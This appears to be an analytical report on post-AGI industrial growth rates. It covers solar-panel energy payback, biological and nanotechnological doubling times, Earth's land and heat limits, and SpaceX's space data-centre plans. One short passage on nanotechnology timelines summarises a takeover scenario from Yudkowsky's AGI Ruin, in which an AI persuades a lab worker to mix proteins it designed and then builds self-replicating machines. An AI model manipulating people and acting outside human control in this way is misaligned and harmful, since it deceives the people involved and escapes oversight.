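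Vasco Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, accepts that Binder has shown an industrial explosion to be possible but thinks his analyses "say very little about its likelihood". This criticism is fair for the one-year doubling time, because von Neumann's method finds the fastest growth an economy could achieve, and Binder's model of the transition has a planner who directs investment to achieve it. Real owners might prefer to consume more, and governments might refuse to allow the factories. One reader of the series asked who would buy all the goods.

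Binder replies that holding back would be hard to sustain, because any country that allowed the robots would soon outproduce the rest. He also calculates that a small initial investment could be enough. If investors put 13% of US output into a fully automated sector each year, about the share that now goes into physical capital, total output would double in about five years. With only 0.1%, it would take about twelve, so weak outside investment would delay the first doubling by several years, not decades. Both figures assume that the automated sector can reinvest everything it makes, and factory data can't be used to estimate how likely governments and owners are to allow that.

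## Physical limits, biology and molecular nanotechnology

Binder estimates from US industrial data that a fully automated economy could double about once a year. Forecasts of doubling in days or weeks need evidence that doesn't depend on how today's factories work. The most careful of these forecasts is based on the energy needed to build a power supply. Others are based on how fast living things grow, and the fastest assume molecular nanotechnology, which nobody has built yet.

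### Solar panels designed to last one year

If a solar panel takes 100 million joules (100 MJ) to make and produces 10 MJ a day, its energy payback time is ten days. Panels that put all their output into making more panels would double in number about every seven days, because new panels start contributing before the old ones have finished paying for themselves:

shortest doubling time = 0.69 × energy payback time

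Large silicon solar panels today take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, but most of their mass helps them survive 25 years outdoors. Binder designed a solar power system that only has to last one year, since durability is worth little in an economy that doubles every few weeks.

His panel is a plastic film weighing about 100 g per square metre, slightly heavier than office paper. Robots would roll it out on the ground and staple it down. The film contains two layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing crystal, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. A square metre takes about 4 MJ to make and delivers 40 W on average over day and night, so it takes 28 hours to generate the energy used to make the film alone.

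The rest of the system takes more energy to build than the panels do. The table shows Binder's figures for a system that has batteries and transmits its power 1,000 km.

| Part of the system | Energy to build, per watt delivered | Payback time |
|---|---|---|
| Panels | 0.15 MJ | 1.8 days |
| Cables, converters and transmission line | 0.57 MJ | 6.6 days |
| Batteries | 0.17 MJ | 2.0 days |
| Total | 0.90 MJ | 10.4 days |

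A payback time of 10.4 days would allow the system to double every week, but this leaves out the energy needed to build the factories that make the parts. An aluminium smelting cell, for example, takes about 2.6 million MJ to build. Making a year's output of aluminium takes 62 million MJ, so the cell uses as much energy in 16 days as went into building it. As with the cost of robot factories, rapid growth leaves little time to spread this energy over the output, because most cells in an economy that doubles every two weeks are only a few weeks old.

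Faster growth therefore makes the payback time longer. If g is the growth rate per day, Binder's figures for the 1,000 km system give

g × (10.4 + 154g) = 1

The 154 represents the factories. The solution is a growth rate of about 5.4% a day, or a doubling time of 13 days. Construction and processing delays raise the doubling time to 16 days.

| Design | Energy payback, without factories | Shortest doubling time, with factories and delays |
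|---|---|---|
| Power used on site, no batteries | 1.7 days | 9 days |
| Power used on site, with batteries | 4.3 days | 10 days |
| Power sent 1,000 km, no batteries | 12.3 days | 23 days |
| Power sent 1,000 km, with batteries | 10.4 days | 16 days |

Binder also finds that the doubling time stays between about ten days and a month for all four designs, even if materials spend up to 12 days in transit at every step of the supply chain.

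Some of the inputs are uncertain. The batteries use a catalyst that researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours, and Binder used Anthropic's AI model Claude to estimate the size of 36 types of plant. For the same output, today's equivalents of most of these plants are one to six times as heavy, but today's delivery vehicles are 19 times as heavy. When Binder used the amount of equipment that industry needs today, the doubling time for the 1,000 km system rose from 13 days to 32, not counting delays. That is still more than ten times as fast as the yearly doubling in his model of the whole economy.

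Growth this fast could not last long on Earth. The world uses about 18 TW, and covering all its land with these panels would provide about 6,000 TW. That is eight or nine doublings, which would take less than five months at 16 days each. Known reserves of iodine and caesium, both used in the perovskite layers, would run out before the panels reached 100 TW, though iodine can also come from seawater and a different design might not need caesium.

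#### Why energy is only one of the limits

Binder's result is an upper limit on growth. It shows that energy need not stop an economy from doubling every few weeks, but other shortages could. In his model of current production methods with robot labour and machines running almost constantly, making all energy free shortens the doubling time only from about seven months to five and a half, because machine tools and steel then become the limit.

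Chips and robots are harder to assess this way. Chemistry sets a minimum for the energy needed to make a sheet of plastic film, which has few parts. A robot has thousands of parts from a long chain of suppliers, and the energy in its materials is a poor guide to how long that chain takes to expand. Even the fairly simple chips in Binder's power converters come from a plant that needs 151 days to process as much energy as it took to build, nearly ten times as long as the aluminium cell needs. Binder thinks complex machinery could plausibly grow more slowly than energy, but does not estimate by how much.

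#### The same system in space

Sunlight is stronger in open space and never stops. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, a panel always facing the Sun receives about 1,360 W per square metre, compared with an average of 200 W at a sunny site on the ground. Factories beside the panels would need no batteries or long transmission lines. If Binder's panels and converters worked equally well in space, their payback time would fall from 1.7 days to about seven hours.

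The doubling time would fall much less, from nine days to about five. This comes from putting the seven hours into his growth equation and assuming similar factories that each take two to three weeks to build. Most of the remaining time is spent building factories, which stronger sunlight does not speed up.

The Moon's long night removes much of the advantage. Batteries that supply power through two weeks of darkness would take nearly two months to return the energy used to make them, and Binder's batteries would also need oxygen because they work by rusting iron in air. A lunar factory would do better to sit on a sunny polar peak or to shut down at night as NASA's 1980 design does.

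The materials would also have to change. In a vacuum the panel could do without its moisture barrier, which takes more than a quarter of the energy used to make the panel. But two-thirds of the panel's mass is plastic, and carbon is scarce in lunar soil. Getting enough carbon for one square metre of panel would mean processing about 600 kg of soil, or six tonnes per kilogram of panel. That is over 100 times as much soil as NASA's lunar factory needs per kilogram of machinery. Thin glass or metal could replace the plastic, but glass breaks easily when rolled up, and either would probably be heavier.

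Binder's short delays also depend on having suppliers nearby, which a new lunar industry would lack. A part shipped from Earth would take days to reach the Moon and more than a year to reach the asteroid belt. Energy would be easier to collect in open space than on Earth, so a space industry is even more likely to be limited by how fast it can make its machines.

### What living things show about doubling times

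Living things are the only machines known to copy themselves completely. In their Forethought note on the industrial explosion, Davidson and Hadshar use them to estimate how fast robots could eventually multiply. They look at animals with brains because they consider bacteria too simple to build an industry, though some bacteria double within hours.

At 29 °C, a fruit fly grows from egg to adult in a week, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. One pair could therefore become about 200 adults in eight days, doubling about every 1.2 days. Rats are stronger and more intelligent than flies, and in good conditions their numbers can double in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that days or weeks is a reasonable limit on how fast robots could double.

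The table applies several of these doubling times to the earlier Mercury example.

| What doubles | Doubling time | Time for 47 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Rats | 6 weeks | about 5½ years |
| Binder's solar system, 1,000 km with batteries | 16 days | about 2 years |
| Fruit flies | 1.2 days | about 8 weeks |
| The fastest algae | about 2 hours | about 4 days |

Flies and rats grow by eating sugars, proteins and vitamins that other organisms have already made, much as a robot might assemble a copy of itself from finished parts. This is an easy form of manufacturing closure. A plant or an alga is a fairer comparison for a lunar factory, because it builds itself from light, water, air and minerals. Duckweed, a small floating plant, can double in a couple of days. But algae and duckweed can't smelt metal or carry power over any distance, and Binder points out that nothing like algae could run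 a real economy.

One reader of Forethought's note objected that biology shows a replication speed machines can reach, rather than an upper limit. Evolution had no reason to find the fastest possible replicator, so a superintelligent designer might find a faster one. The objection is right about what physics allows, but it doesn't help much in predicting an industry's speed, because the industry would also have to make things that no animal makes, such as furnaces, rockets and computers.

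Davidson and Hadshar suggest that tiny replicators could follow an instinct to stop multiplying and start building larger machines, or could take instructions from an AI. They admit that there is no way to send arbitrary instructions to a fruit fly's brain. Another reader proposed engineered animals that multiply as quickly as flies, then merge and transform into large biological robots, as a caterpillar turns into a butterfly. The robots would build ordinary mines and factories. Growing the animals might take weeks, but the factories would double more slowly.

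Epoch AI warns that such comparisons turn into "reference class tennis", in which each side picks the example that suits it. Someone who expects fast growth can cite flies, and a sceptic can cite elephants. The analogies still rule out the claim that anything complex enough to move around and respond to its surroundings must take years to copy itself.

They are an even weaker guide to space. An insect is mostly water, and carbon makes up roughly 15% of its mass. A tonne of flies contains as much carbon as about 1,500 tonnes of lunar soil. Some asteroids have plenty of both water and carbon, but living things there would still need warmth, pressure and protection from radiation.

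### Why molecular machines might copy themselves within hours

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, Drexler based molecular nanotechnology on assemblers, machines that would hold reactive molecules in exact positions so that they bonded where the designer wanted. An assembler could make many things, including copies of itself. In his example, each assembler copies itself in 1,000 seconds, so one becomes 68 billion after ten hours. Within two days they would outweigh the Earth if they had not run out of raw materials long before.

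The first argument for such speed is that smaller machines can copy themselves faster. If a robot arm is a thousandth as long and its parts still move at the same speed, each movement takes a thousandth of the time because it covers a thousandth of the distance. The small arm has as many parts as the large one, so it can build a copy of itself a thousand times as fast. Davidson and Hadshar add that small objects have more surface for their mass, which lets them take in materials faster.

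A molecular factory might also achieve manufacturing closure more easily. Robert Bradbury, a programmer who wrote about computers built around stars, once asked Robert Freitas, who had worked on NASA's lunar factory study, what advantage nanotechnology had over larger machines. Freitas answered that "the parts count is lower". In *SPACE*, a post to the Extropians mailing list, Bradbury (1999) put the number of part types at only 10 to 15, because the parts are chemical elements. A conventional factory needs separate methods for making bearings, seals and chips, while a molecular factory could in principle make all of them with the same process.

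#### Energy limits on small replicators

Energy supply limits how fast even small machines can replicate. Breaking all the chemical bonds in a kilogram of silica, a common component of rock, takes about 31 MJ. Suppose a solar-powered machine at the Earth's distance from the Sun uses a third of the light it receives and needs 30 MJ to make each kilogram of new machinery. To double every 1,000 seconds, it could have a mass of only about 20 g per square metre of sunlit area, a quarter as much as office paper. At 1 kg per square metre, doubling would take about 13 hours.

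Binder reaches a similar conclusion for nanotechnology on Earth. If it has to store power overnight and send it long distances, it faces nearly the same overhead as his solar-power system and still takes weeks to double. He can't rule out a doubling time of several days if it can do everything where the sunlight lands.

*Against Planet-Eating Nanoreplicators* argues that no other source of power could avoid this limit. Fusion is already difficult because even building-sized reactors are too small, and deuterium, a fusion fuel, is rare even on bodies that have water. That leaves sunlight, and the best place to use it to take a planet apart is the day side of Mercury.

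The sunlight that reaches Mercury, about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ W, provides far too little power to dismantle the planet quickly. Even if all of it went into lifting rock against gravity, removing the whole planet would take more than 300,000 years, however fast the machines could copy themselves. Any faster plan must put collectors in space and send their power to the surface, as Armstrong and Sandberg's does.

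### Bradbury's estimates of 11 days and one year

Bradbury had already proposed the same loop of collectors and launchers in 1999. He estimated that nanotechnology could dismantle the whole planet in 11 days. A million-tonne seed would have to double 48 times in that period, or about once every five and a half hours.

Sunlight alone could power this. A follow-up post, *Planetary Dismantlement* (Bradbury 1999), assumes collectors of about 1 kg per square metre and enough energy to break every atomic bond in the planet. Lifting a kilogram of rock off Mercury and breaking all its bonds takes about 40 MJ. At Mercury, a square metre of collector that converts a third of the sunlight gathers that much in under four hours, which would allow a doubling about every two and a half hours. The 11 days therefore leave some room for losses.

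Bradbury also wrote a simulation of the process, in which the main limits were the thickness of the collectors and the time needed to move them to the far side of the Sun. In the same discussion, *SPACE*, Eugene Leitl accepted his assumption about nanotechnology but objected that it did not change how much power a planet's surface could take. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* argues that heat is also the main objection to Armstrong and Sandberg's much slower schedule.

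Bradbury suggested that lasers tuned to the receivers might waste only 10–30% of the power, and that the launchers could throw the rock out while it was still molten, so that it carried heat away. Molten rock at 2,000 K would remove perhaps 1.5 to 2 MJ per kilogram, and lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes about 5.5 MJ on average as the planet shrinks. If receivers and launchers together were 75–80% efficient, the rock could carry off all the waste heat from lifting it. But the machinery would have to work beside molten rock, and diamond, the usual material in designs for molecular machines, turns to graphite at around 1,800 K in a vacuum.

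His other answer was to spread radiators around the planet. He calculated that, at the temperatures diamond-like materials can stand, the radiators would need to form a sphere about 20 million km in radius, more than a third of Mercury's distance from the Sun. To get that far within 11 days, parts leaving Mercury would have to average over 20 km a second, about five times the planet's escape speed. That takes some 25 times as much energy per kilogram as escaping the planet, and faster copying would not reduce it. Bradbury accepted that he needed to calculate more carefully where the heat would go.

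The next year, in *SPACE*, Bradbury (2000) gave a longer estimate for a larger project. He put the theoretical limit for reorganising some combination of Mercury, Venus, the asteroids and perhaps the Moon or Mars at about one year, and expected the practical limit to be within a factor of ten or so. Overcoming Venus's gravity takes nearly 90 times as much energy as overcoming Mercury's, and doing so in a year would use more than 1% of the Sun's output.

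Both figures count from the point when suitable machines exist. Neither includes the time needed to invent them.

### The dispute over whether molecular assemblers can work

The best-known critic of Drexler's proposal was Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist. In a 2001 article in *Scientific American*, Smalley argued that controlling a chemical reaction means controlling every atom near it, and that enough mechanical fingers to do this would not fit in the space because the fingers are themselves made of atoms. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. He also expected atoms to stick to the fingers that moved them.

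Drexler replied that his design did not need to grip every atom separately. It would bring one reactive molecule to the right place, where it would react by ordinary chemistry. Ribosomes, the structures in cells that assemble proteins, already build complicated molecules in a set order without gripping each atom.

The two debated again in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003. Smalley accepted that ribosomes and enzymes do precise chemistry, but argued that because they work in water, they could not make materials such as steel or crystalline silicon. Drexler answered that his factories would use neither enzymes nor water, and that machines in a vacuum would push molecules together mechanically. Smalley did not believe that simple mechanical movement could control reactions well enough.

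The disagreement between Smalley and Drexler matters a lot for space industry. If Smalley was right, molecular machines would be much like living cells and need water and carbon, which are scarce on the Moon and Mercury. If Drexler was right, they would work best in a vacuum and could make almost anything whose elements are in the local rock.

The US National Academies reviewed the question in 2006 and did not settle it. Their committee accepted that researchers could calculate how molecular manufacturing might perform in theory. But it found no reliable way to predict the speeds, error rates and efficiency that real systems would reach, or which research would lead to such systems. It recommended funding experiments that could test the theoretical models.

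Experiments have since made Smalley's objections look less decisive. In 2008, researchers in Osaka used the tip of an atomic force microscope to swap individual tin and silicon atoms on a surface at room temperature, so atoms do not always stick in the wrong place. They wrote the letters "Si" with 12 atoms in about an hour and a half. At that rate, placing a million atoms would take about 14 years. In 2013, chemists at the University of Manchester built a molecular machine that joined amino acids in a set order, but it handled only three and was far slower than a ribosome.

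Protein design has advanced much further, and AI now does a large part of it. Drexler suggested in 1981 that designed proteins could serve as the first molecular tools and help build sturdier ones. This route starts with molecules that work in water and would have to lead to machines that work without it. Nobody has yet made a self-copying assembler, or shown experimentally that one could make the wide range of products a space industry needs.

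### How long AI would take to invent nanotechnology

The fastest forecasts also need AI to invent molecular manufacturing quickly. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a "fast takeoff" as AI going from human-level intelligence to superintelligence in minutes, hours or days. The book is sometimes cited for a transformation within days, but this definition covers only the AI's gain in intelligence. In a 2003 essay, Bostrom expected the first superintelligence to develop molecular manufacturing quickly, but he didn't estimate how long that would take.

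In a discussion of AI and economic growth, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that he mainly expected growth of about 5% a year until everyone suddenly died and AI remade the world. His 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* describes one way this could happen. An AI emails DNA sequences to a laboratory and persuades someone to mix the resulting proteins, which form its first molecular factory. The factory makes tiny replicators that run on sunlight and build themselves from elements in the air. This route skips the gradual growth of a robot industry, but it depends on a design that works with almost no experiments. Replicators that build themselves from air would also need a new design for Mercury or the Moon.

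In a passage quoted by Epoch AI, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, expects a vast population of superhuman AIs to develop molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft "a year or two into this process" of AI-driven research.

In the Epoch AI essay, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Anson Ho reply that this combines two claims. The first, which they find quite plausible, is that AIs would improve very quickly once they took over AI research. The second is that enough extremely capable workers could invent such technologies in a couple of years. That depends on how hard each technology is to develop, which they say almost nobody has tried to work out. Developing a nuclear weapon was much harder than developing an axe, so a forecast needs to account for the difficulty of the technology as well as the quality of the workers.

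Their reply leaves Cotra's estimate without much support, but does not show that it is wrong. It would take a separate estimate of the necessary research to do that. Suppose nanotechnology would take human scientists another 40 years, half of it spent on thinking and half on experiments. If AI makes the thinking 100 times as fast and the experiments four times as fast,

years needed = 20 ÷ 100 + 20 ÷ 4 = 5.2

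AI would have to make the experiments about 11 times as fast to finish in two years. It might run many at once, or replace most of them with simulations. Some experiments would still have to wait for earlier results, and a laboratory can't test a molecular tool until it has made one.

The 40-year figure is only an illustration. About that much time has passed since *Engines of Creation* was published, and nobody has built an assembler, though few scientists have worked on one. A reader of Forethought's note suspected that a superintelligent AI would need only one laboratory and a few days. That claim is hard to test because nobody has published a list of the experiments such an AI could skip. A study like the one Denain and Ho propose could help by comparing AIs that work at human speed with AIs that work a hundred times as fast.

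If nanotechnology did double in hours, the research and the journey would account for nearly all of the time needed. The most fuel-efficient direct path to Mercury takes about three and a half months, almost ten times as long as Bradbury allowed for dismantling the planet.

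## When growth on Earth would move into space

Binder's doubling time (about a year) and Forethought's (eventually days or weeks) describe industry on Earth, and neither comes with a date for the first large shipments into space. An estimate for space industry also needs to include when industry would start expanding into space and how much equipment it would start with there. Both depend on how many more times industry can double before it runs out of room on Earth, and on whether anyone has a reason to leave sooner.

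### The room left on Earth

The world uses about 2 × 10¹³ W, and about 8,500 times as much sunlight, 1.7 × 10¹⁷ W, reaches the Earth. Energy use could therefore double about 13 times before it matched the sunlight, but that would take perfect collectors over all land and sea. Binder's plastic panels from Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* would supply about 6 × 10¹⁵ W if they covered all land. That is 300 times present use, or about eight doublings. Covering the oceans too would add fewer than two more.

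Carl Shulman's figure is slightly higher than Binder's. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, he suggests that very efficient panels might collect 5–10% of the sunlight, which would take nine or ten doublings and provide a million watts or more per person.

Going from today's energy use to a complete Dyson swarm, which would capture the Sun's whole output, takes 44 doublings. At most 13 of them can happen on Earth, because the sunlight that reaches the Earth is 31 doublings short of that output.

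| Doubling time | 8 doublings (panels on all land) | 13 doublings (all sunlight reaching the Earth) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 8 months | 13 months |
| 1 year | 8 years | 13 years |
| 2 years | 16 years | 26 years |
| 1 year at first, halving after every three doublings | 5 years | just under 6 years |

These times leave out the slow start. The first three doublings of electricity take about five years in Binder's model, so eight doublings would take about ten years if the rest took a year each. On the other hand, energy is only a proxy for industrial output. If machines did twice as much with each watt, industry could double once more on the same power supply.

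Some estimates of the land needed for solar power are too low. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that the sunlight on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts would be enough to raise energy use a hundredfold. That figure leaves out the energy that panels lose. The panels in Binder's estimate deliver about a fifth of the sunlight that strikes them, so the panels for a hundredfold increase would cover about a third of the world's land.

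Binder expects copper to run short only after solar panels cover most of the land, but his figures imply that it would happen sooner. Covering all the land would take about 5.3 billion tonnes of copper. Known resources are about 1.5 billion tonnes, enough for less than 30% of it. Engineers would probably switch to aluminium wiring rather than give up the last two doublings.

### Waste heat as an earlier ceiling

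Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat, which the Earth has to radiate into space. The planet absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ W of sunlight and radiates the same amount. If fusion or fission plants release extra heat, the surface warms until the outgoing radiation balances it again. Radiated power rises with the fourth power of temperature, so, starting from an average surface temperature of 288 K,

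warming = 288 × [(1 + extra heat ÷ 1.2 × 10¹⁷)^¼ − 1]

| Extra heat | Compared with present energy use | Doublings from today | Warming, without climate feedbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10¹⁵ W | 100 times | 6½ | about 1 °C |
| 2 × 10¹⁶ W | 1,000 times | 10 | about 11 °C |
| 8.5 × 10¹⁶ W | about 4,000 times | 12 | about 40 °C |

The last row is the fusion example from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. The oceans would delay this warming only briefly, because that much heat would warm their top 50 metres by about 2 °C a month.

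The heat would cause trouble much earlier. A hundredfold increase in energy use would add about 4 W of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface, roughly as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Climate scientists expect that doubling to cause about 3 °C of warming once feedbacks such as extra water vapour and melting ice have taken effect. An economy running on fusion would face serious warming after six or seven doublings, one or two doublings before an economy running on Binder's panels would run out of land.

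Solar power adds much less heat, because the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway. If panels are darker than bare land and absorb ten percentage points more of the sunlight, covering all land would add about 3 × 10¹⁵ W, and lighter surfaces elsewhere could offset some of it. Waste heat is therefore the first limit on nuclear power, while land or metals are more likely to limit solar power.

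People might stop well before either limit. Shulman points out that a very rich society could afford to leave the oceans empty and move industries that use a lot of energy into space. Computing would be easiest to move, since its products are information and nobody needs to live near the machines.

### Whether anyone would leave before the Earth is full

Davidson guesses that Earth has room for so many orders of magnitude of growth that one country could gain a decisive lead without going to space. Energy use could grow by less than this suggests, about two and a half orders of magnitude with Binder's panels and about four with all the sunlight that reaches Earth. But a country that grew even a hundredfold while its rivals stood still would dominate them.

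In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Davidson argues that space might let a country lock in its dominance but would not usually create it. If each country's share of the Solar System matched its share of the world economy, the leader would gain no new advantage by hurrying, and a trailing country could not overtake it. But in a race where the winner takes nearly everything, a country with 60% of world output could claim more than 90% of the resources in space. Davidson considers this possibility a key uncertainty.

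Stone expects work on a Dyson swarm to start by 2060 and thinks a weaker country or company could overtake the leader by moving first. It might already own mining equipment in space, or it might invest on a scale its rivals consider ruinous, while they spend everything on competing with each other on Earth. It might also disguise the project as asteroid mining, though Stone gives this only about a 20% chance of working, and even then not for long.

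In Stone's model, the first mover's collectors cover about 80 times their original area after four years. A rival who started then would need $40 billion to match the first mover's original $500 million. But if the rival's economy had doubled every year, it would be 16 times as large, and catching up would take only five times the share of output that the first mover spent. If it had tripled every year, the share would be about the same. A head start in space is therefore worth much less if industry on Earth is growing almost as fast.

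Daniel Kokotajlo made a related objection. Anyone who can build self-replicating industry in space can presumably also build it on Earth, so every country with the technology would start expanding there immediately, and none would wait long enough to give another a decisive lead.

Shulman thinks a lead of about a year could be enough. Twelve doublings in a year would multiply a first mover's machines by 4,096, and its robots might be on the Moon and all the asteroids before anyone else arrived. That is plausible for the Moon, but a fuel-saving trip to Ceres takes about 15 months. Reaching the whole asteroid belt within a year would require much faster and more expensive trips. The first mover would also need other countries to accept its claims or to be unable to challenge them.

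#### Land and permits

Growth could also move into space early if building on Earth became expensive or illegal. Ariel Ekblaw, founder of the Aurelia Institute, told GZERO Media (2026) that data centres in orbit would reduce pressure on land, water and power grids.

Shulman doubts that permits would hold back growth on Earth for long. Some governments would welcome the factories, as the United Arab Emirates has welcomed construction in Dubai, and the success of those countries would push others to relax their rules. A small country could host the first few doublings but would soon run out of space. Covering the United Arab Emirates with Binder's panels would supply about a sixth of the energy the world uses now. Covering Saudi Arabia would supply about four times present world use, and covering the Sahara about 18 times, which is just over four doublings of present use. After that, solar-powered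 growth on land would need permission from many more governments.

Industry in space might need permits too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests a ban on owning space resources, or a rule that anyone using them needs approval from the United Nations. Such rules might apply only once the space economy reached 1% of the Earth's. If the space economy then doubled every year and the Earth's had stopped growing, it could match the Earth's in under seven years. Governments would therefore have to agree on the details well before the rules took effect.

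### A small seed now or a large seed later

Space industry could start early from a small seed, if someone expands into space before growth fills the Earth, or later from an enormous industrial base. As with the initial investment in Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a larger seed makes growth happen earlier but doesn't raise the growth rate, so doubling the seed saves only one doubling time.

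Suppose the equipment is ready, and one group immediately sends 1,000 tonnes to space. Growing to the 10²³ kg of industry in the earlier Mercury example takes about 56½ doublings, or 56½ years at one doubling a year.

A second group waits eight years while the Earth's economy doubles eight times. It then spends the same share of that larger economy and sends a seed of 256,000 tonnes. This seed needs only 48½ doublings, so the second group also finishes 56½ years from the start. Waiting doesn't delay it, because industry grew as fast on Earth as it would have grown in space.

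If the two doubling times differ, then for groups that spend the same share of the economy,

delay caused by waiting = number of doublings on Earth × (doubling time on Earth − doubling time in space)

When industry grows more slowly in space than on Earth, the result is negative and the group that waits finishes first. The table keeps the doubling time on Earth at one year. Its last column assumes the group that waits also spends a share of the economy a thousand times as large.

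| Doubling time in space | 1,000 tonnes at once | 256,000 tonnes after 8 years | 256 million tonnes after 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 28 years | 32 years | 27 years |
| 1 year | 56½ years | 56½ years | 46½ years |
| 2 years | 113 years | 105 years | 85 years |

A much larger share is plausible once the Earth is full, because companies that want to keep expanding would have few other places to build. They would have enough energy to launch 256 million tonnes. Even at 5 billion joules per kilogram, about ten times what a large methane-fuelled rocket uses to reach low orbit, the launches would use less than three days' output from solar panels covering all land. Building enough rockets and launching them without damaging the atmosphere would be harder.

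A young space industry would probably double more slowly than industry on Earth, which is a reason to wait. NASA's lunar factory takes 17 months to double even on the faster of its two growth curves. A small early industry would also depend on the parts today's launchers could deliver, whereas an economy 256 times as large could send far more. Solar power is an exception, since it could grow faster in open space than on Earth.

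The benefit of an early start in space depends on how fast industry on Earth doubles. If it doubles every month, it covers the land in eight months, before a spacecraft on the fuel-saving route could reach Ceres, so an early start could save only a few months. If it doubles every two years, covering the land takes 16 years, and a small group that left at once could build a great deal before the large shipments began.

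The two plans can also be combined, with a 1,000-tonne project continuing to grow in space while the Earth filled up. If it doubled every year, it would reach 256,000 tonnes after eight years. That is only a thousandth of the largest shipment in the table, so the extra mass would hardly affect the finishing date. The experience gained might affect the date much more, because eight years of running refineries in lunar dust would show which machines last. The large shipment could then start multiplying soon after it landed.

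The date when space industry reaches a tenth of the size of Earth's also depends on whether the comparison allows for growth on Earth. Suppose space industry starts at a millionth of the size of Earth's, both double every year, and Earth's industry stops growing after eight years. Space industry would reach a tenth of the starting size of Earth's industry after about 17 years. It would take about 25 years to reach a tenth of the size of Earth's industry at the time, because the ratio between the two would stay the same for the first eight years.

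## Forecasts from space companies and space economists

Companies will probably expand into space before the Earth is full only if someone pays them to. By 2026 several had chosen AI developers as their early customers, since these developers need ever more electricity and could get it from almost constant sunlight in orbit. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, plans to launch AI data centres built on Earth and later to make them on the Moon. Analysts who study the space business expect much slower growth. Nearly all of these forecasts use calendar dates rather than years after AGI, so they are mainly useful for estimating how much space industry might already exist when AGI arrives.

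### SpaceX's targets for orbit and the Moon

SpaceX expects the first AI satellites "as early as 2028", according to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its June stock market listing. Its long-term goal is to launch 100 GW of computing power every year. At 100 kW per tonne, that would take a million tonnes of satellites a year, or 10,000 flights of Starship, a reusable rocket meant to carry 100 tonnes.

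Musk has since named earlier dates. Ehsan (2026), in *Musk Says Nvidia Data Centers Hit Orbit in 2027*, noted in August that Musk's new date was a year ahead of the filing. By November the target was the third quarter of 2027, with "massive scale" by 2029, according to Liang (2026), in *Musk targets 3Q27 launch for Nvidia-powered space data centers*. SpaceX's web page *STARMIND* describes the first model as a satellite 70 metres across with an average of 120 kW of computing power. SpaceX has asked US regulators for permission to launch up to a million data centre satellites. A million of this model, all made in factories on Earth, would use 120 GW, about 0.6% of the world's present energy use.

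The lunar targets are far larger. The Space Review's *Musk’s Moon mania* quotes a memo from February 2026 in which Musk wrote that lunar factories could put 500 to 1,000 TW of AI satellites into deep space each year. That is 25 to 50 times the world's energy use. A mass driver, an electromagnetic launcher on the Moon, would throw the satellites into space without rockets. Musk gave no schedule for the factories, but he wrote that a "self-growing city" on the Moon was potentially possible in less than ten years. *‘Pure insanity’* (Gerut, 2026) reports that he said on an earnings call in August that robots would help build the factories.

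At 100 kW per tonne, 1,000 TW of satellites would have a mass of 10 billion tonnes. SpaceX intends to ship the chips from Earth, but the chip plant it is planning with Tesla and Intel has a long-term goal of 1 TW of chips a year, a thousandth of what those satellites would need. Musk also wrote that the plan would harness "a non-trivial percentage of the Sun's power". If satellites were added at a steady 1,000 TW a year, reaching 1% would take almost four billion years. Reaching it sooner would require the factories to keep multiplying, and a target for yearly launches doesn't show how fast they could do so.

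### How SpaceX has done on earlier targets

SpaceX has missed many of its target dates. ABS News Service's *Elon Musk Floats Plan for Moon-Based A.I. Satellite Factory* (2026) reports that in 2016 Musk predicted a cargo mission to Mars by 2018, but the mission has still not flown. In May 2025 he planned to send Starships to Mars from 2026 and to land 500 there in 2033. Nine months later he put the Moon first and said that a city on Mars would take more than 20 years.

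SpaceX is developing a lander for a Moon landing that NASA once planned for 2024, according to Scientific American's *SpaceX’s AI pivot promises the stars. Could it cost NASA the moon?* The US government now wants a landing by 2028. Ryan Westerdahl, a former SpaceX engineer, told Gerut that Musk is "usually off by a few years".

SpaceX has also done things many people doubted it could. It landed a rocket booster in 2015 and has since reused one 34 times. Within three years of launching its first Starlink internet satellites in 2019, it had the largest satellite network in low orbit. It therefore seems reasonable to allow for an error of a few years in the forecast for the orbital data centres, which build on satellites SpaceX already makes. That allowance is probably too small for the lunar factories. SpaceX can test rockets and satellites often and cheaply enough to learn from failures,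 but it has never run a mine or a refinery.

A large-scale space industry would need far more launch capacity than exists today. SpaceX estimates that the world sent about 220 tonnes of payload to orbit in 2012 and 2,600 tonnes in 2025, so the yearly amount doubled about every three years and eight months. Musk told investors in August that the company was working towards a million tonnes a year and eventually 10 million. The table shows when the world would reach those amounts if payload kept growing at the 2012–2025 rate or doubled every year.

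| Payload to orbit per year | Compared with 2025 | At the 2012–2025 growth rate | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tonnes | 38 times | 2044 | 2030 |
| 1 million tonnes | 385 times | 2056 | 2034 |
| 10 million tonnes | 3,800 times | 2068 | 2037 |

The first of these dates may be too late in each case, because Starship should carry several times as much as today's Falcon 9 and fly again much sooner. But the plan requires Starship to fly very often. According to Fortune (2026), Musk thinks 20 to 30 Starships could make 10,000 flights a year, compared with SpaceX's record of 165 launches in 2025. Each ship would have to fly about once a day, and within about a month it would have flown more times than any Falcon 9 booster has.

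SpaceX's lawyers are more cautious than Musk. Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) quotes an earlier version of the filing, in which SpaceX warned that orbital data centres and settlements on the Moon rely on unproven technology. US law requires companies to list such risks, and doing so protects them from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence that the plan will fail.

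### When satellites would need material from the Moon

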